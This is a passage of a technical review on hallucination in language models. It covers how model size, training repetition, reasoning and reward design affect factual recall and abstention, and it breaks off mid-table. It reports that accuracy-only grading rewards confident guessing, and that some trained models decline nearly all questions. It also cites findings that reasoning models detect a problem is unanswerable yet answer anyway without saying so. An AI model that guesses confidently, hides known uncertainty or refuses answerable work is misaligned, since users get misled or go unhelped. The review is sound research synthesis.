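A second comparison of existing models found an even closer link between size and factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 questions whose answers a model cannot derive from other knowledge, such as the year a particular museum opened. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variance in accuracy.

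The design of the test makes this trend look cleaner than it is. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped about 15% of them because a smaller model had answered correctly and a larger one had not. Li also excluded some models that refused to answer very often or that post-training had damaged. However, the trend does not depend entirely on these choices. On SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, size accounted for 90% of the variance in published scores among ten open models.

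Li's comparison over time is better evidence that factual recall depends on scale. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If better training methods could store more facts in the same number of parameters, newer models would recall more than older ones of the same size. Reasoning did improve at a fixed size, with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rising by about two points a month.

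Models of the same size can differ considerably in accuracy. When Li used the trend to estimate a model's size from its accuracy, the 90% range ran from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Some of this spread comes from differences in how often models decline to answer, rather than in how much they know. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, while the older model declined 15%. Since a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, Claude Sonnet 4 may know just as much as the older model.

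For mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number of active parameters did. Facts therefore seem to be spread across the whole network.

Li's results also show that recall depends on how often the training text states the particular fact, and that the frequency of the topic is only a crude measure of this. For entities with Wikipedia pages in at least 16 languages, the models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the correct founding or opening year only 47% of the time. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened. The models also invented answers most often when asked for years, where almost any four-digit number looks plausible. They answered 37–47% of these questions wrongly, compared with fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

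### Training models on known facts

To isolate the effects of model size and data, researchers have trained models from scratch on facts they control. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a place of work determined by the employer. A model could not infer the random details from anything else, so its accuracy on them showed how much it had stored.

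Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage in bits, where one bit distinguishes between two equally likely possibilities. A birth date drawn from 67,200 options takes about 16 bits, and all of one person's details take about 47. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, mostly in varied wording, the models stored about two bits per parameter, so they needed about 23 parameters per person. With 100 presentations, they stored about one bit per parameter and needed about 47 parameters per person.

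*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites the estimate of two bits per parameter alongside another of about 3.6 bits, and cautions that both apply to sufficiently trained models and a specific amount of data. The estimates don't establish how capacity changes as the number of facts grows.

At the estimated two bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Ordinary training falls far short of this, partly because the rest of the text interferes with learning facts. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for useful facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for those that appeared 1,000 times. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address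 might identify a Wikipedia page, the 20-fold loss shrank to a twofold one without adding parameters.

The number of real facts a model can memorise depends on its size in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on a table of company records and found that the number of facts a model could memorise rose in proportion to its parameters. With fewer than about 35 passes through the data, the models learned almost nothing accurately, and the gains levelled off only at around 1,000 passes. Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers facts that appear only once, which is far less repetition than these models needed.

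Lu, Li and colleagues estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes to memorise the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database. They extrapolated this from models less than a thousandth of that size, the largest of which had half a billion parameters. They also found that later facts could overwrite earlier ones. A model trained only on the longitudes of companies recalled 21% of them, but after further training on book authors it recalled none. A rare fact that appears only early in pretraining may be lost in the same way.

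"More data" can mean more mentions of the same facts or a larger number of facts, and these have opposite effects on the error rate of a model of fixed size. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on statements from a Google database, such as the names of the tracks on an album. Each statement appeared once per pass, so longer training on a fixed set repeated each statement more often. Larger models and longer training produced fewer wrong completions when the set of statements was fixed. When the number of statements grew but model size and training length stayed the same, the models made more errors because they had more to memorise.

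Even when trained on only 1% of the database, the best model was wrong about roughly 5% of the statements it had seen, or about 1.5% when the software always chose the most probable token. Reaching 5% took a model roughly ten times as large as is usually recommended for that amount of text, and at least 20 passes through the data. That much repetition made the models worse on statements they hadn't seen, and every model got at least half of those wrong. Hron and colleagues also found that the remaining errors of larger models were harder for automatic detectors to catch.

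Learning can also be abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), models learned invented biographies mixed with web text. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero below a certain model size, then rose quickly to above 60%. A higher share of biographies lowered this threshold, and raising the share at a fixed model size produced a similar jump. These jumps are compatible with the smooth trends that Smith and colleagues and Li report. If small models can learn common facts but only large models can learn rare ones, average accuracy over many facts will rise gradually with size.

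These experiments show that model size and repetition each cause better recall, which comparisons of finished models cannot show. But the models were small, and most of the facts appeared in simple, uniform sentences. Recall in a deployed model also depends on whether a user's question leads the model to retrieve what it has stored.

### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded on either task in more than half of its gradable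 attempts.

The model counted as recalling a fact only if it correctly answered four questions about it without seeing the passage. Two questions followed the direction of the original text and two reversed it. For the statement that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question would be "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and a reverse question would be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

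GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first and 11–12% with reasoning. Most of their errors on these facts were therefore failures of recall.

The two criteria exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because storage requires success on one of two tasks and recall requires success on all four. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would appear to store 99% of the facts and recall only 66%. The questions about one fact aren't independent, so the distortion should be smaller. Even when Calderon and colleagues used an easier standard, counting only the direct questions, GPT-5 recalled only 83% of its stored facts.

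Other results support the distinction between storing a fact and recalling it. On reverse questions, GPT-5's recall of stored facts fell to 74%. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise associations that they often failed to produce. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But without reasoning, it recalled 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

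In the Gemma 3 family, increasing model size from 1 to 27 billion parameters reduced the share of facts that the model had not stored from 85% to 23%. Failures to recall stored facts became more common, peaking at 40% of all facts when the models answered without reasoning. This is partly because the smallest model had stored only 15% of the facts, so its recall failures couldn't exceed 15%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that size mainly improves storage and doesn't necessarily improve recall. Ordinary pretraining is also inefficient. The largest model hadn't stored 23% of the facts, though Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model a quarter as large would have room for all of Wikipedia.

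The wording of pretraining text may affect whether a model can later recall a fact. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if the pretraining data had phrased it in several ways. Adding more varied text about the same facts might therefore improve recall when adding identical copies would not.

### What reasoning recovers

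Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers may help it recall facts that it has stored but can't recall directly. Among models designed to reason, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as stored but not directly recalled, but only 5–20% of the facts that the models had not stored.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism by switching reasoning on and off in the same models, which kept size and pretraining constant. First, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, another set of short factual questions. The repeated phrase carried no information, so the benefit must have come largely from the extra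 computation. A single copy of the phrase helped less, and on SimpleQA, fillers of 4,096 tokens or more gave lower accuracy than one of 2,048.

Meaningful reasoning helped further. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got the right one when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from the reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when they replaced the list with meaningless text. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts worked better than filler of similar length.

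This method carries its own risk of hallucination. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41% of the time when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The gap shrank but did not disappear.

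Li found a smaller benefit from reasoning, averaging 2.3 percentage points across 30 pairs of models or settings, and 12 pairs showed no improvement. This is likely partly because several models refused to answer more often when they reasoned. Li counts refusals as failures, while Calderon and colleagues leave them out of their grades. Reasoning also gave no benefit on Li's hardest questions, which concern facts that many models probably never stored.

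Training may also improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason in the way that best retrieves their own knowledge unless prompted to, and that reinforcement learning can train them to reason this way. This would raise accuracy without adding parameters or facts.

### When a larger model would help

Whether to buy a larger model depends partly on why the current one gets a fact wrong. If the model never stored the fact, the remedies are more parameters, more mentions in the training text or an outside source. If it stored the fact but cannot recall it, reasoning and further training are cheaper to try. A developer can get some indication of the cause by asking the same question with reasoning switched on, or by supplying the opening of a passage that leads up to the answer. A model that then answers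 correctly and consistently has probably stored the fact, as long as the passage doesn't give the answer away.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that future gains in factual accuracy may depend less on scaling than on better use of what models already store. That is plausible for the facts they tested, but those came from Wikipedia, one of the most accessible sources of training text, and much of what users ask about is more obscure. On Li's hardest level, which includes little-cited researchers and obscure institutions, the best models answered only 22–28% of the questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Neither Li nor Smith and colleagues tested whether the models had stored the facts they failed to produce. The controlled experiments suggest that models never stored many facts this rare. If so, a larger model could still learn some of them, provided its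 training text repeats them often enough.

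## Testing the training: rewards for guessing and new facts

A model can still output "I don't know" when asked about a fact it has never stored. Whether it does depends on its training, which researchers can change without changing the number of parameters. The theory introduced earlier, that training favours guessing, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with new experiments. In that paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors.

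### Why true text can produce false statements

Training text contains mistakes, and a model can repeat them. Kalai and colleagues set this cause aside by assuming that every statement in the text is true. They then prove that a model that is bad at judging whether statements are valid must also write falsehoods.

Any language model can act as a judge, because it gives every statement a probability. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|. The test is an equal mix of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and false ones picked at random. The theorem is

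share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of test misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ compares the model with real text. It is the difference between the total probability that each gives to the statements the model judges valid.

Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often in writing, but the training text covers only 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The model gives each of the 800 birthdays the correct probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads that probability evenly over 365 dates, so each statement gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The model therefore misjudges 200 of the 1,000 true statements and none of the false ones, an error rate of 10% on the whole test. Since δ is zero here, by the theorem at least 19.7% of the model's output is false. Counting directly gives 19.9%,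 because the model writes about the unknown people 20% of the time and picks a wrong date in 364 cases out of 365.

The model could avoid these errors by never mentioning the 200 people, but pretraining penalises this. It minimises the average of −log p(x) over real text, where p(x) is the model's probability for statement x. A true statement with a probability of zero makes that average infinite. More generally, suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the statements judged valid by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities so they sum to one. δ is the size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor when the factor is one. Unless δ is zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, so training pushes δ towards zero. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense.

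Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to questions and count abstentions as valid responses. A model that matches its training text abstains about as often as abstentions appear in that text, and still has to answer the remaining questions.

### Facts seen once

In the birthday example we knew that 20% of the people were missing from the training text. A developer can estimate this share by counting the facts that appear only once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Imagine ten statements, of which six give Einstein's birthday, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different private individual's. Two of the ten statements appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next one concerns somebody new is 20%. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but a hundred million in the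 same proportions give the error floor of about 18% calculated earlier. Kalai and colleagues also prove that this floor cannot be raised much, because in the same setting an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1%.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. By changing how often the statements repeated, they raised the share of facts seen only once from 0% to 100%. The share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows this share to stay below 100% because the models' calibration also worsened.

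They then fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies. For the model T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%, while the share of facts seen only once stayed the same. The repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it wrote those more often and uncertain ones less often. Its accuracy stopped improving, whereas ordinary training would have kept raising it. For two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. Larger and smaller models of each type responded in the same direction. All of these models are tiny by current standards. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the study tests, reviewed it.

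Rare facts do not explain every error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, probably because models represent text as tokens, not letters. Models also often invent academic references, although few references should appear only once in the training data, since authors and publishers mention a paper in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

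### The best policy under a grading rule

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to abstain, but a test that gives no credit for abstaining favours even a long-shot guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench scores replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer may still beat an honest abstention.

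The threshold rule described earlier, which links the penalty for an error to the confidence a model needs before answering, follows from a short calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). If we want the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, we set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L, which gives L = t/(1 − t). Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.2 points from answering when an error costs one point, and −0.6 when it costs three.

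No single confidence threshold suits every question. Making up what an acronym stands for does little harm, but making up a lift's capacity limit could get someone injured. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which include the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They acknowledge that real users rarely give a confidence threshold, so these tests resemble ordinary use less closely.

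### What happens when the penalty is stated

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two OpenAI models when they announced their research in 2025. The *Nature* article repeats the comparison with and without a statement that errors are not penalized.

| Model and condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
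| o4-mini, 2025 announcement | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, 2025 announcement | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the 2025 comparison, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini was told that wrong answers carried no penalty, its wrong answers rose from 21% to 77% and it overtook o4-mini on accuracy. Its parameters were the same in both conditions, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining to answer, not from a lack of knowledge.

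In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four larger models. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The wrong-answer figures in the table are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point. The last two columns show the net score without the safeguard.

| Model | Correct / wrong | Correct / wrong with safeguard | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
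|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 7 | 14 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. But with a stated penalty of one point, the safeguard improved every model's score.

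Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard, most of all for Grok 4. But the models didn't apply the threshold rule well, answering too often for how reliable they were. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher.

This experiment changed the model's instructions but not its training. It shows that scoring by accuracy discourages caution, but showing that rewarding accuracy makes a model guess would require a training experiment.

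### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Researchers first suspected that fine-tuning causes hallucination because it often trains a model to state facts it never stored, which may teach it to make confident statements without knowledge. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. Miao and Kearns cite a study by Kang and colleagues that also found more hallucination after training on unfamiliar data.

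In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of training on the same two models, which kept size and pretraining constant. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the averages when the models had no documents to consult.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / wrong / abstained |
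|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32% / 53% / 15% | 23% / 61% / 16% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 25% / 75% / 0% | 21% / 79% / 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 20% / 34% / 47% | 10% / 11% / 79% |
| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 37% / 63% / 0% | 29% / 71% / 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining better than an error | 31% / 21% / 49% | 19% / 13% / 69% |

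Fine-tuning on correct answers made both models worse. Llama's wrong answers rose by 22 percentage points, as its abstentions fell by 15 points and its correct answers by seven. When the models were given retrieved documents, the same kind of fine-tuning raised Llama's wrong answers by only five points and improved its accuracy. That supports the suspicion about unknown facts, because an answer in the documents is no longer unknown. The fine-tuning probably did other damage too, since it cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83% to 16%.

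A method called R-Tuning tries to avoid this by training the model to say when it doesn't know an answer. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was correct, they replaced the target answer with "I don't know" before fine-tuning. The model then gave fewer wrong answers, but it also gave fewer correct ones and abstained on questions it could answer. On GSM8K, the R-Tuned model declined to answer 91% of the problems and solved 2%.

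### How reinforcement learning removes abstention

Reinforcement learning needs only a score, called a reward, for what the model produces, not a target answer. In the method Wei and colleagues used, the model writes a group of responses to each question. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

Suppose the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. If a group contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know", all four responses get −1 and the model learns nothing. If the group contains a correct answer, the abstention's reward is below the group average, so abstaining becomes less likely. This reward can therefore make abstaining less likely, but never more likely relative to wrong answers, and in the experiment abstention almost disappeared.

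Developers often train reasoning models in a similar way, on mathematics or coding problems with answers that a program can check. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects abstention. It uses 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. A model's score is the share of these questions for which it declines to give a definite answer.

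Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. In each pair, the first is a reasoning model that other developers made from the second, so both have the same size and pretraining. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. When a question left out a detail, they often invented it. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

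Reasoning models sometimes detect that something is wrong with a question but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in the written reasoning that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that these models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers.

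Tülu 3, an open project, helps locate the cause because it published its model after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly raised abstention, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers then lowered it. The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning.

Size made almost no difference in the same tests. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 70 or 405 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so its errors could hide small differences. The questions also test something narrower than factual knowledge, because the question alone often reveals that no answer exists.

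Reasoning does not make guessing inevitable, since the cautious model in OpenAI's 2025 comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini, is a reasoning model. The reward used in training is more likely to be the decisive factor.

### Rewards that credit "I don't know"

The simplest alternative is a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. In a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is now −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely. With two correct answers, one error and one abstention, the average is +0.25, so the abstention becomes less likely. In general, training favours abstaining when a group has more wrong answers than correct ones, which is the threshold rule with t at 50%.

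In Wei and colleagues' experiment, training reduced Llama's wrong answers from 53% to 21% of all questions and lowered its accuracy by about one point. Accuracy was six points lower than with the reward that gives no credit for abstaining, though some of those six points were presumably lucky guesses. The abstentions were selective, since the share of answered questions that Llama got right rose from 38% before training to 60% after. Abstaining at random would have left that share unchanged.

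Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama with documents on CRAG. The thresholds in the table follow from the reward rule, since the average reward is 2p − 1 for answering and a fixed amount for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
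| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed more than a quarter of the errors and lowered accuracy by about one point. The next increase removed fewer errors and lowered accuracy by six points.

Other experiments found similar trade-offs. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen 3 4B on multiple-choice medical questions with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining. The model's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it declined to answer 41% of the questions, which leaves about 49% correct. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B learned to express uncertainty instead of giving wrong answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original level.

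Wei and colleagues repeated their training on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, which allows a direct comparison of the effects of size and reward. These results are for CRAG with documents.

| Parameters | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45% → 38% | 45% → 16% |
| 7 billion | 49% → 50% | 38% → 17% |
| 32 billion | 56% → 58% | 27% → 18% |

Before the training, going from 3 to 32 billion parameters reduced wrong answers by 18 points. Changing the reward reduced them by 29 points in the smallest model, which then gave fewer wrong answers than the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, but also far fewer correct ones. After the training, larger models still answered more questions correctly but no longer gave fewer wrong answers. The hallucination rate used for AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by the number of questions answered incorrectly or declined.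 By this measure, the trained models get worse with size, from 26% to 44%, because the larger ones make a similar number of errors but decline fewer questions.

This result comes from one model family and one set of questions, and the models were trained on similar questions. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that size mainly determines how many questions a model gets right, while the reward determines whether it guesses or abstains on the rest.

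### When models stop answering

If the reward for abstaining is too high, a model can learn to abstain on every question. In the medical experiment, Granite 3.3 2B, a small model from IBM, almost never abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. *KARL* (2026) describes the same failure under a fixed three-way reward. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, so the model abstains more and more until it stops answering.

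The model may then be unable to recover. If every response in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, so nothing pushes the model to try an answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A scoring rule can reward the right policy most and still work poorly in training, because the model may get stuck before it finds that policy.

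The opposite problem arises if a model never abstains, because training can only reinforce responses that the model produces. In the experiment with Granite and Qwen, rewarding abstention had little effect on open-ended questions because the models hardly ever abstained.

A crude grader can also lead a model to decline almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, Llama declined about 96% of the questions and answered almost none correctly. Such a check may reject correct answers with unexpected wording, which would train the model not to answer.

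*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a way to train models that use search by adjusting the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. The reward is larger on questions the model is unlikely to get right, and it falls if the model begins to abstain too much overall.

Another approach is to have the model always answer but state its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. *TruthRL* describes one such reward, which gives (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the squared difference between c and that result. A model that is right with probability p then expects

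p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

The expected reward is highest when the model reports its confidence honestly (c = p), where it equals p². This is never negative, even for an uncertain answer, so the model has no incentive to abstain. The software around the model can hide any answer whose confidence is below the threshold that suits the user. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* favours a reward of this type. Wei and colleagues object that a model that always answers will still produce false statements, however accurate its confidence, which is true unless someone acts on the reported confidence.

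### Unfamiliar questions and facts the model knows

Every threshold depends on the model's estimate of its own reliability, which may be wrong on new kinds of question. Under the three-way reward, a model should attempt a question only if it is more likely than not to be right. On CRAG without documents, Llama was right on 70% of the questions it attempted. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts and was not part of the training, it was right on only 34%. Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 74% to 40%. Both models abstained far more on MuSiQue, so their estimates did fall on the harder questions, but not far enough. The training did carry over to mathematics. On GSM8K, the model with the three-way reward solved slightly more problems than before and declined only 3% of them.

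Abstention is also a poor remedy when the model has stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that such failures account for most of the errors that the strongest models make about facts from Wikipedia. Saying "I don't know" then prevents a false statement but also gives up a correct answer that the model might have reached by reasoning. But in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning did not improve abstention on unanswerable questions and sometimes made it worse. A developer who adds reasoning to improve recall therefore needs to check separately that the model still declines to answer when it should.

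## Testing the architecture: errors that build up, and designs of equal size

Changing the reward makes a model abstain more often, but the model still can't delete a token once it has written it. A wrong choice therefore stays in the context for the rest of the answer, and the model may write more false statements that agree with it.

### How one wrong word leads to others

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect "snowballing". They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. GPT-4 replied that it isn't, because 13 × 745 = 9,677. The correct product is 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

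A transformer does limited computation for each token, probably too little to test whether a large number is prime in one step. Yet GPT-4 began 96% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98% that way. That first token was often little better than a guess, and the explanation that followed had to be consistent with it.

The full test had 500 questions about prime numbers, 500 about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and 500 about whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. Zhang and colleagues then took each false claim from a model's explanations and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%, so most of these errors did not come from missing knowledge.

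The experimental design may exaggerate both results. Within each set the correct answer was always the same ("yes" for the primes, "no" for the other two), so a tendency to give one answer could explain some of the low accuracy. Every claim in the follow-up test was false, so a model inclined to reject claims would also do well.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed all errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. Reasoning before answering prevents a hasty "yes" or "no", but a mistake in the reasoning can lead to more mistakes in the same way.

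### Why longer answers contain more errors

If snowballing is common, accuracy should fall as an answer gets longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed that accuracy falls but found a different cause. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and checked each statement against Wikipedia and Google. When the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of supported statements fell from 94.5% to 90.5%.

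The researchers tested for snowballing by planting errors in the opening sentence of a biography, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and letting the model continue. The planted errors lowered the first sentence's accuracy from 97% to 83%. The second sentence's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, and the text after the first sentence was as accurate overall as it was without the planted errors. In biographies without planted errors, a false statement made the next one slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no detectable effect on the statements after that.

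Length alone didn't explain the decline either. GPT-4o wrote a 200-word section on a person's career equally well after 100 words of other text and after 400. But accuracy fell when the model had to write more about one topic. It was 82.5% when the model wrote 400 words on a person's early life and another 400 on their personal life, and 85.4% when each 400-word answer covered both topics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then more doubtful ones.

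A wrong birth date is a mild test of snowballing because little else in a biography depends on it, whereas a wrong profession might lead to an entire false career. The experiment covered only one model, so it can't show whether size matters. Still, it offers an explanation of the decline based more on knowledge than on architecture. A larger model should have more reliable facts to use before it runs out.

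### Do larger models decay faster?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that bigger models are less reliable because they "snowball mistakes faster". The study tested 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, all with reasoning switched off. The prompts came from three benchmarks: FActScore, which asks for biographies; LongFact++, which covers a wide range of topics; and WildHallucinations, which uses subjects from real conversations with chatbots. Claude split each answer into separate claims and checked whether web sources supported them. Chakrabarti did not validate Claude's labels against human judgements.

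For each model, Chakrabarti estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative rise by the end. The table gives these estimates for Qwen3 and the final rates they imply. The final rates are approximate because the starting rates and the rises come from slightly different statistical models.

| Parameters (billions) | LongFact++: start | Relative rise | Implied end | WildHallucinations: start | Relative rise | Implied end |
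|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
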